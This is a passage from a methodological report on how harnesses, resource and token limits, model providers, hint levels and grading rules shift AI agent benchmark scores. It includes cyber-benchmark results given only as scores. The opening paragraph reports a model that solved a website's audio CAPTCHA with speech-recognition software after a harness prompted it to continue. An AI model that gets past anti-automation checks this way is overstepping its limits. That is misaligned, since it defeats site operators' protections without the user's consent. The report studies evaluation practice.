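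A harness can also raise a score in ways a user might not want. In one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. With three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user for help. Two of them ended the attempt there, and the model scored zero. The third, OpenJiuwen, sent a standard message telling the model to continue. After the second such message, GPT-6 Astra solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA with speech-recognition software and received full marks.

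### Whether a developer's own harness is best

Developers can design a native harness around their own model and train the model to use it, so models might score higher with their native harnesses. On Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 hard tasks from the 54 benchmarks, the three strongest models scored higher with their native harnesses than with Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 rose from 19.5% to 28.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 15.9% to 20.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11.0% to 13.4%. These gains are seven, four and two tasks, from one run each. Shi and colleagues note that Terminus-2 offers only a command line, without built-in tools for images or the web. Over all nine models tested, attempts also timed out more often with Terminus-2 (42% compared with 26%).

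The native harnesses had no clear advantage over better-equipped rivals. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra and trailed the leader by 2 to 5 points. Those deficits are weak evidence against Codex because the leader was the highest scorer among four alternatives. On 63 tasks, picking the highest scorer among four equally good harnesses would add about 4 points by chance.

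Comparing two models in the same harness can give a different result from comparing each in its developer's own harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by 19 tasks when both used PI but lost by five when both used OpenHands. When each model used its developer's harness, GPT-6 Astra led by four tasks, 35 to 31. When each used its best harness, it led by two tasks, 38 to 36.

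## Experiments that change computing limits or model providers

An agent's commands run on a real machine, and its model usually runs on a company's servers. The machine and the servers can each change a score even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes how the company noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

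### Six resource settings for one agent

Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Container software enforces these amounts through two settings. It reserves the guaranteed allocation for the container, and it shuts the container down if usage reaches the kill limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt, but the leaderboard's hosting service tolerated short overruns.

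Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, ranging from a strict limit at the recommended amounts to no limit. The table shows three of them.

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

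Raising the resource limits to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in score was within the noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but increased the score by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents being able to use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

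In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on each other), a tight memory limit can favour one model's usual approach over another's. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can work under a generous limit.

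The effect went in the same direction in other Claude models, but its size varied. If that variation is more than noise, the gap between two models depends on the memory limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times at each memory setting, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If those runs varied as much as the SWE-bench Verified runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the standard error of that difference would be about 1 point. The difference could therefore be due to chance, although the score also rose steadily across the settings in between.

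### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Anthropic advises benchmark makers to specify separately the computing resources a task is guaranteed and the limit above which it is killed. It recommends a gap large enough to prevent spurious crashes but small enough that scores at the two levels stay within noise of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. However, small experiments meet it more easily because noise can hide a real difference.

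Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, used this method. According to Snorkel AI, which supported the work, tests of the previous version had shown that models failed some tasks because the budget was too small. The Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

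Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output length. Some of those failures may have occurred because the team had not turned on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

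### More time for slow harnesses

Time limits can also explain part of the harness effects in the previous section, where Terminus-2 timed out more often than the developers' own harnesses. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired edition of version 2.0. Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout.

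With those limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. This means Codex scored higher with these models mostly because it was faster.

Extra time helped weaker models less. Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but levelled off with many tasks unsolved.

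Terminal-Bench grades whatever files the agent has left behind when it times out, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. An evaluator who automatically scored timeouts as zero would report a lower score from the same attempts.

### Token and cost limits that change a ranking

Evaluators often limit tokens instead of time. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a low limit can hide part of the progress between them. AISI also estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the strongest models complete with an 80% success rate. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

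AISI's 2.5-million cap understates what models can do but keeps them comparable. AISI explains elsewhere that without the cap, models succeed on so many of its narrow cyber tasks that it can't calculate these task lengths.

A dollar limit can reverse the ranking of two leading models. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave models 160 accounting tasks with budgets of $1 to $50 per task. They converted each budget into tokens at the model's own prices, assuming that 90% of the tokens were input. The score is the average share of grading criteria that an answer meets. In the table, the scores at $5 and $10 are the scores at $1 plus the published average gains.

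| Budget per task | Claude Fable 5: tokens allowed | Claude Fable 5: score | Muse Spark 1.1: tokens allowed | Muse Spark 1.1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 71,420 | 11.8% | 645,160 | 47.2% |
| $5 | 357,140 | 42.2% | 3,225,800 | 51.3% |
| $10 | 714,280 | 48.5% | 6,451,610 | 51.8% |
| $50 | 3,571,420 | 55.2% | 32,258,060 | 51.9% |

Meta's Muse Spark leads by 35 points at $1, and Claude leads by about 3 at $50. Claude's lead is less certain, but Claude also led by 3.8 points on the benchmark's main leaderboard, and that lead narrowly remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

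The reversal comes mainly from price, since a dollar buys nine times as many Muse Spark tokens as Claude tokens. When the token allowances are roughly equal, Claude scores slightly higher. It scores 48.5% with 714,280 tokens, against 47.2% for Muse Spark with 645,160, and 55.2% with 3.6 million, against 51.3% for Muse Spark with 3.2 million. A price cut could therefore change the ranking at $1 without any change in either model. The ranking by cost is still the relevant one for a customer with a fixed budget.

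Very tight token limits can also reverse rankings because some models use more tokens to reach an answer. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with caps of 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. With a cap of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.4% on GSM8K and gpt-oss-20b scored 48.6%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.3%, at least 12 points ahead of every other model.

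Some of these leads depended on which models finished their answers. On MATH-500, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b scored highest overall, but Qwen3 32B scored highest on the questions that all four models finished. Those questions tend to be easier, so that comparison is also biased. These caps are also far below what current reasoning models normally use.

A larger budget doesn't always change how models rank or raise their scores. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in all three attempts from 32.3% to 55.9%. GPT-5.4's share rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%, but it led at every level. Benchek and colleagues found that three models scored slightly lower with unlimited tokens than with a limit of 5 million. The researchers suggest that a visible limit pushes a model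 to commit to an answer.

A model that often runs out of tokens may not do much better with a higher limit. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, a set of security challenges, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a flat result like this could mean either that more computation doesn't help with those tasks or that the test prevents the model from using it well.

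### The same open model from different providers

Many companies sell access to the same open model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each and keeping the rest of the setup the same. Scores differed between providers for every model. Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

Many of the differences came from failed requests. When an evaluator sends requests faster than a provider allows, the provider rejects some of them with a rate-limit error. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly, but a provider rejects a random 10% of them even after the retries. The score falls to 72%. If the evaluator left out the rejected questions, the score would be about 80%.

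Epoch AI chose this rule because it was testing providers, and a customer who gets no answer has a real problem. But the rule widens the gaps between providers, so those gaps do not measure how much the quality of the answers differs. For its public benchmark results, Epoch AI resolves nearly all errors before it reports a score.

Retries don't fix low token caps. A reasoning model works through a problem before stating its answer, so a response that is cut off early may contain correct reasoning but no final letter to grade. Gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly. Epoch AI excluded providers whose stated caps were too low for a model, but some of the remaining providers cut responses off below their advertised limits.

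Other faults produce no error message. When gpt-oss ran on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, Bedrock did not receive the requested reasoning level. The model performed the same at all three levels, so an evaluator could have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help. The software interface can also affect scores. MiniMax, a developer cited by Epoch AI, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

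A more recent test measures answer quality more clearly because it compares providers with a fixed reference. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, produced the reference by running the official versions of three open models on its own hardware. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest output limits scored at most half as much as the reference. With gpt-oss-120b, some providers scored 22% on a test of tool use, compared with 37% for the reference, because they read and formatted the model's tool calls differently. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most providers' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

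These gaps are probably larger than on an ordinary benchmark because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the tests favour harder questions and omit categories that do little to separate providers. Even so, the results support the conclusion of *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) that a model's name alone does not identify what a customer is using.

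### Whether to count infrastructure errors

Evaluators disagree about which failures should count against the agent. Benchek and colleagues exclude runs that fail because of a provider error but give zero to a model that uses up its budget without submitting an answer. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI infrastructure software, likewise excludes harness faults but scores a missing solution as zero, because dropping it would reward models that give up. *TerminalWorld* (2026) reports the pass rate both with and without the attempts that hit errors, which were 2.5% to 5.5% of the total.

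Excluding errors is fair if they occur at random, as when a provider has a brief outage, but less fair if they tend to occur when the agent is already failing. Suppose an agent solves 50% of all its attempts and 5.8% end in a crash, the rate at Anthropic's strictest setting. Excluding the crashes would raise the score to 53.1%. This treats the crashed attempts as if they would have succeeded as often as the others, but Anthropic found that most of them would have failed.

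Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts from their analysis of why agents fail, classing them as infrastructure errors. If those errors were more common on long or demanding tasks, the remaining attempts would make the agents look better than they are.

### Other developers' models and the time of day

Anthropic ran its memory experiments on Claude models. The company says the same trends seem to hold for other developers' models but has not tested them rigorously. Buchanan and colleagues varied the time limit for models from several developers, but their results don't show how those models respond to a memory limit. Anthropic also lists network bandwidth and the number of tasks running at once as possible influences, but it measured neither.

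Anthropic's staff have noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they haven't measured the effect. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, asked an older model the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variation in its average score to daily and weekly cycles.

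Their own figures suggest a much smaller effect, or none. On a scale from 0 to 1, single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of 0.082 from chance alone. The observed standard deviation of the averages was 0.083. The analysis also tested nearly 90 cycle lengths at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. About four would have looked significant by chance, and the analysis found six.

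## Experiments that change the level of hints

Evaluators can also vary how much information they give the agent in the prompt. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on security flaws in web applications. With only the application's address, it succeeded on 16.1% of the flaws. When the prompt also included the flaws' locations and types, it succeeded on 33.0%. The model, harness and step limit stayed the same.

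Hints can show which step of a task a model fails at. If a model can't complete a task alone but succeeds once the prompt names the right file, it had trouble finding the file. Hints also keep scores above zero, because when every model fails every task, the scores can't show which model is closest to succeeding. A hint can also supply knowledge that a user would have. An evaluator worried about misuse by a trained specialist learns little from a test in which the model has to work out everything alone.

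Some hints add information, such as the location of a fault. Others put the same information in a different format, such as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) instead of a paragraph. An evaluator can also split the task into steps and ask about them in turn, which shows the model what order to work in. Benchmarks often number their hints as levels, which suggests a single scale from less help to more. That can be misleading when a higher level also makes the prompt longer or changes its format.

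### Nineteen records in a training competition

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark from this history. Each task gives the agent one record's training script and asks it to match the next record. The 21 records yield 19 tasks, because the team left out one of the 20 steps between them that came only from a software upgrade.

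The score is the fraction of speedup recovered. If record i takes tᵢ minutes, the next record takes tᵢ₊₁ and the agent's script takes t′, then

FSR = (tᵢ − t′) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁).

The third record, for example, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes by introducing Muon, a new method of updating the model's weights. If an agent's script takes 28.8 minutes, it has saved 2.6 of the 6.5 minutes and scores 40%. An unchanged script scores zero, a slower one scores below zero, and one that beats the human record scores above 100%.

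The benchmark averages this fraction over the 19 tasks, so a task with a small speedup counts as much as one with a large speedup. The last record saved only 3.5 seconds, and an agent that matches that saving scores 100% on the task. The same saving on the Muon task scores about 1%.

Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five search methods and six hint conditions. They ran every combination on every task with three seeds, which took 6,840 runs averaging about ten hours each. The simplest method, flat search, generated independent versions of the script and kept the fastest. The other four built on the best script so far, and two of them also tried to repair scripts that crashed.

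Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The table shows the average percentage recovered with hints, calculated from the published scores for the five search methods.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode (level 1) | 41 | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| Text description (level 2) | 20 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Mini-paper (level 3) | 16 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
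| Pseudocode and text | 33 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| All three | 36 | 34 | 20 | 23 |

A higher-numbered hint level doesn't always help more. O3-mini recovered 41% with pseudocode but only 16% with the mini-paper, even though the instructions for drafting mini-papers said to include the pseudocode. The extra length may explain the drop. Adding the text description to the pseudocode also lowered o3-mini's score, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model makes poorer use of long prompts.

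DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to failed attempts at complex changes. All three hints together, however, raised its score to 34%. O3-mini led R1 by 28 points with pseudocode and by 2 points with all three hints. With all three, R1 was ahead under two of the five search methods and tied under another.

The averages for Gemini and Claude depend on a minority of successful runs. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the top and bottom quarters of the results and averaged the rest, both models scored close to zero.

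The comparison between hints and no hints is flawed because the prompts also differed in their planning instructions. Only the prompt without hints included an instruction to think of ideas, break them into steps and write pseudocode before coding. The difference in results therefore combines the effect of adding the hint with the effect of removing this instruction.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being tested, wrote the first drafts of all the hints, which people then checked and edited. They missed at least one error, in a published example that describes raising a setting called the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as a threefold increase, when it is 20%. R1 might also find hints in its own style easier to follow. It did poorly with single hints, which doesn't suggest such an advantage, but it gained more than any other model from combining them. To rule out such an advantage, a model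 outside the comparison would have to write the hints.

More documentation didn't help on one hard task, the twelfth record, which relies on a programming tool called FlexAttention. The tool was released in August 2024, possibly too late for o3-mini and R1 to have seen it in training. When the team added a guide with worked examples to the prompt, o3-mini's score fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

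The starting script also helps the model, because every task begins from the best human code up to that point. In another experiment, o3-mini received all three hints but had to build on its own earlier output. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it recovered 60% of the second.

These models date from early 2025, and AI agents have since set records in the speedrun itself. *Aster* (2026) describes an agent that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, and METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April 2026. The AI company Prime Intellect tested newer models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. It scored each model by how much it closed the gap between a 3,290-step baseline and the 2,600-step human record, which is similar to the fraction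 of speedup recovered. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, which included Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Prime Intellect gave the agents no internet access. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on other people's proposals. Given the newer results, the 2025 scores without hints are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The newer results don't show whether current models still do better with pseudocode than with a mini-paper, because none of these efforts compared hint formats.

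### The same gain on three scales

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, with more information provided at each level. At level 0, the agent receives only the program's code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a report of where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the developers' fix. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did better still at levels 2 and 3.

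AgentCyberRange has two tracks, each with three levels of hints. On the web track, level 1 adds the locations of the flaws and level 2 adds their types. The network track tests how far an agent can spread through a company's internal network. On this track, level 1 adds a map of the network and level 2 adds details of specific weaknesses. GPT-5.5 had the highest scores on both tracks.

Researchers can express a gain as a difference in points, a ratio of the two scores or a change in log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

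| Benchmark and model | Less help | More help | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 (level 0 to 1) | 3.5% | 9.4% | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| AgentCyberRange web, GPT-5.5 (level 0 to 2) | 16.1% | 33.0% | 16.9 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| AgentCyberRange network, GPT-5.5 (level 0 to 2) | 31.7% | 46.3% | 14.6 | 1.5 | 0.62 |

CyberGym's gain is the smallest of the three in points but the largest as a ratio and in log-odds. AgentCyberRange's web gain is larger than its network gain on every scale, but the margin varies: it is 16% in points and 52% in log-odds.

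Percentage points are the natural scale for measuring how many more tasks will succeed. A ratio is useful when a task is a chain of steps. If a hint completes exactly the first step, the score without the hint divided by the score with it estimates how often the model completes that step unaided. For GPT-5.5 on the web track, this would be 16.1/33.0, or 49%. The estimate is wrong if the hint also makes later steps easier. Log-odds are convenient for comparing models with very different starting scores, because a model that already scores 60% can't double its score, but its log-odds can still rise by any amount. Anyone who claims that hints help weak models more than strong ones should therefore say which scale they used.

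Gains at each hint level can also show where agents fail. On the web track, adding the locations of the flaws raised success rates by up to 21.8 points, while adding their types had a smaller and less consistent effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding the flaws is a major obstacle. In support, they report that GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. On the network track, the map barely helped several agents, and details of specific weaknesses helped more. That track has only eight networks, so its results are less certain.

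At level 0 in CyberGym, the agent can look for any flaw in the code, but an agent that finds only a different, genuine flaw from the target fails the task. The level 1 description identifies the target flaw, so part of the gain from level 0 to level 1 comes from a clearer instruction.

### Questions that lead to the answer

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional security competitions. In each task, the agent must find a secret string. In unguided mode, the agent receives only the goal. In guided mode, the task is split into steps, each with a question for the agent to answer, and the last question asks for the secret string. The questions can give information away. For example, asking which file contains the account credentials reveals that a file contains them.

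The table covers four of the models and shows how many of the 40 secret strings each one found in each mode, with one attempt per task. The last column gives partial credit for the questions answered correctly.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |

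A different model leads in each column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o swap places between the two modes, but chance could easily explain differences of one or two tasks. Across all eight models, guidance raised the number of successes from 31 to only 35 of 320, and three models did slightly worse with it.

The two modes also had different step limits, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided agent had five for each question. On a task with five questions, the guided agent had 25 steps in total but only five to find the secret string.

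Guidance did extend the range of the test. No model solved a task without guidance if it had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o with guidance solved one that had taken 52 minutes.

Partial credit is still useful for small models. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) scored models on Cybench's 171 separate questions because these distinguish small models better than the 40 complete tasks do. A small specialist model answered 36 correctly, compared with 13 for the general model it was built from, though questions from the same task aren't independent.

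### When more help lowers the score

O3-mini's results with longer hints suggest that extra help can hurt. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of extra help by giving a small model increasing amounts of a worked solution to mathematics competition problems. The solutions came from a related model that reasons at length. The small model solved 36 to 50% of the problems without a hint and another 23 to 33% with part of the solution.

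Success was non-monotonic on 68 to 75% of the problems, meaning that the model succeeded with one hint but failed with another that revealed more of the solution. Fan and colleagues suggest that later parts of the solution can distract the model.

Luck could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the model answers once at each hint length and always has a 95% chance of success. It would succeed at 25 lengths in a row only 28% of the time, which is within the reported range. To show that longer hints do harm, an experiment would need many answers at each length and a fall in the success rate larger than chance would produce.

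*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using agents that carry out tasks on websites while receiving video from a camera worn by the user. In 30 of the tasks, the scene changes while the agent is working, which sometimes makes its earlier choice wrong. The team ran these tasks with no alert, with an alert that the scene had changed, and with that alert plus an accurate description of the scene. The video and its timing were the same in all three conditions, so the results on each task can be compared directly.

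| Model | No alert | Alert | Alert and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 25 of 30 | 26 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 13 of 30 | 15 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 of 30 | 8 | 9 |

No model's total fell as the help increased, but DeepSeek's total combines opposite effects. Compared with the alert alone, the description helped DeepSeek on tasks where it needed to replace its earlier choice but hurt it on tasks where that choice was still right. DeepSeek sometimes selected an object that had just come into view instead of the one the user had asked for.

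These effects are too small to establish with one run per task. The largest change in the table is a net four tasks, which can't reach significance in McNemar's test no matter which individual results changed.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced the video with text stating exactly what the user wanted. On the same 200 tasks, Kimi's success rate rose from 39.0% with the video to 77.5% with the text, while Terra's rose from 87.0% to 94.0%. Terra's lead therefore shrank from 48 points to 16.5. Most of the original gap came from Terra being better at using the video and the original requests to work out what the user wanted, which the text version no longer tested.

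These experiments suggest that more help doesn't always raise scores. The best evidence is from the speedrun, where o3-mini did much better with pseudocode than with either longer format under all five search methods. EgoUseBench adds a plausible example of how correct information can mislead an agent, but it has too few tasks to measure the harm.

### Which level should be the headline

AgentCyberRange uses level 0 for its main score, while CyberGym uses level 1. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, also chose level 1 when they tested small open models on ten CyberGym tasks. They consider it the most realistic level because a developer often has only the code and a bug report. They argue that levels 2 and 3 "leak parts of the solution".

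That is a good reason to avoid level 3 when measuring what a model can do with a bug report. The objection is weaker when measuring what an attacker could do after a software company publishes a fix. Many users take time to install fixes, and in the meantime anyone can read them. Level 3 imitates this situation by giving the agent only information that a real attacker would also have.

Low hint levels have the opposite problem, because failure at an early step hides skill at later ones. GPT-5.5's 16.1% on the web track, for example, is half its success rate for a user who already knows where the flaws are and what kind they are.

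A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of hint level can change a comparison between models. Suppose each task has two steps, finding the right approach and carrying it out. Model A finds the approach 60% of the time and carries it out successfully 50% of the time. Model B finds it 30% of the time and carries it out successfully 80% of the time. If the two steps are independent, the long-run scores are as follows.

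| Hint (hypothetical) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 24% |
| The right approach | 50% | 80% |
| The complete solution | 100% | 100% |

Model A leads by 6 points without a hint, but model B leads by 30 when the prompt includes the approach. When the prompt includes the complete solution, their scores are indistinguishable. Model A is the better choice when the model has to work alone, and model B is better for an expert who already knows the approach.

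The headline score should come from the hint level that matches the information the intended user would have. A claim that a model can work independently should be based on a score without hints. Anyone making a safety decision about misuse should also consider the best-informed user who might plausibly attempt it, because a low score without hints is weak evidence of how much the model would help that person.

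### How to design a hint experiment

Every hint level should use the same tasks. If the evaluator gives hints only on the hard tasks, the hinted score may be lower because those tasks are harder. Using the same tasks also allows a paired analysis.

Each hint level also needs a fresh context and a clean environment, because an agent that has just attempted a task with a detailed hint may still have the hint in its conversation or find its old files on the machine. Cybench's guided mode deliberately carries the agent's memory from one question to the next. This makes sense for a series of steps, but success on a later question may then depend on what happened earlier.

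The evaluator should finalize the hints before seeing the results. Someone who writes hints after reading one model's failures will tend to address that model's weaknesses, which gives it an advantage. For the same reason, none of the models being tested should write the hints. The rest of the prompt and the step limits should stay the same across hint levels, which was not the case with the speedrun's planning instruction or Cybench's two modes. If the hints differ greatly in length, a control hint of similar length with no useful content would show whether length alone lowers the score.

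A check for leaked answers should cover both the hints and the models' training data. To check a hint, the evaluator can test whether a model can produce the answer from it without doing the work the task is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues made a similar check for EgoUseBench, testing whether anyone could solve a task without watching the video. When they found such a shortcut, they rewrote the request or chose another recording.

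Even at level 0, a model may have a hidden hint if its training data included the answer. Many of the speedrun's records were public early enough that the tested models may have trained on them. Wang and colleagues checked for this problem in CyberGym by separating out the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended. At level 0, the model reproduced five of them, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. At level 1, it succeeded on 5.6% of the newer flaws and 9.7% of the older ones, a difference that chance could explain. These results don't suggest that memory accounts for the level 0 score, but five successes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

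Finally, the evaluator should report every model's score at every level, along with the uncertainty in the change from one level to the next. An average over levels would hide the swap between models A and B, and reporting only each model's best score would favour models that happened to suit one hint format. Testing every level takes many runs, and the speedrun's six conditions took six times as many as one would have. If there are too few runs to cover every level, dropping a level is better than using different tasks for different levels, because the remaining scores can still be compared.

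## Experiments that change the grading

Testing a new hint, harness or time limit requires running the agent again, and scores can change by chance between runs. To test a change in grading, an evaluator can save the outputs of a single run and grade them with both the old and new grading. Any difference in score then comes from the grading, and it is exact for those outputs. If the grader is a model, its verdicts can vary, so the evaluator can repeat the grading to measure by how much. Regrading also usually costs far less than running the agent again.

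Regrading the same outputs shows how much two graders disagree, but not which of them is right. Someone still has to determine the correct verdicts, usually by reading a sample of the outputs. A grader can reject a correct output (a false fail) or accept a wrong one (a false pass).

| Grader | Typical false fail | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | The model gives the right answer in words, but the software looks for a letter | The software assigns an option to a reply that never chose one |
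| Exact match | The right value has different rounding or formatting | A guess happens to match |
| Test suite | A working program differs in a detail that the instructions never mentioned | No test covers the part that is missing |
| Model judge | The judge prefers another style or position on the page | A wrong answer is fluent and convincing |
| Human grading | The grader misreads an unusual but sound solution | A hurried grader misses a plausible error |

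### Finding the answer in a reply

Software that grades a multiple-choice test has to find the chosen option in the model's reply, and it needs a fallback rule for when the choice is unclear. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the rules of eight benchmarks that ask questions about images. Some count an unclear reply as wrong, some pick an option at random, and some pick the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. One question in MMAD, a test of spotting industrial defects, asked whether a part was defective. A model replied, "The object is a nail." The software matched this to "Yes", the correct answer, because of overlapping letters.

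Hasan and Lwowski graded the same 1,670 stored replies from each of five small open models under both the closest-spelling rule and a strict rule that counts a reply without a letter as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% under the closest-spelling rule and 52.2% under the strict one. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and 44.4%. The other three models answered in clean letters, and their scores didn't change. A model that answered in letters and scored 60% would therefore rank below Llama and Pixtral under the closest-spelling rule but above both under the strict rule.

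Neither rule was accurate. People read 110 of the replies that lacked a letter, without seeing the correct answer or how any rule had graded them. They judged that the model had chosen an option in 23% of these replies, and the correct option in 17%. The closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct and the strict rule marked none. If that sample is typical, the two models' real scores were on average 5 or 6 points above the strict result and about 16 points below the closest-spelling result.

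A reply can also contain several letters, since reasoning models often discuss a few options before settling on one. Eleven of the 13 scripts published with MMAD keep the last letter and two keep the first. Hasan and Lwowski found that this choice changed one reasoning model's score by 9.5 points. Fallback rules matter less for the strongest models, which usually follow the requested format.

Exact matching has a similar weakness, as when CORE-Bench's grader rejected rounded numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after Anthropic fixed that fault and others and switched to a less restrictive harness. Because the harness changed too, the two scores don't show how much of the 53-point gain came from grading. Regrading the original outputs would have shown this.

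### Tests that reject working programs

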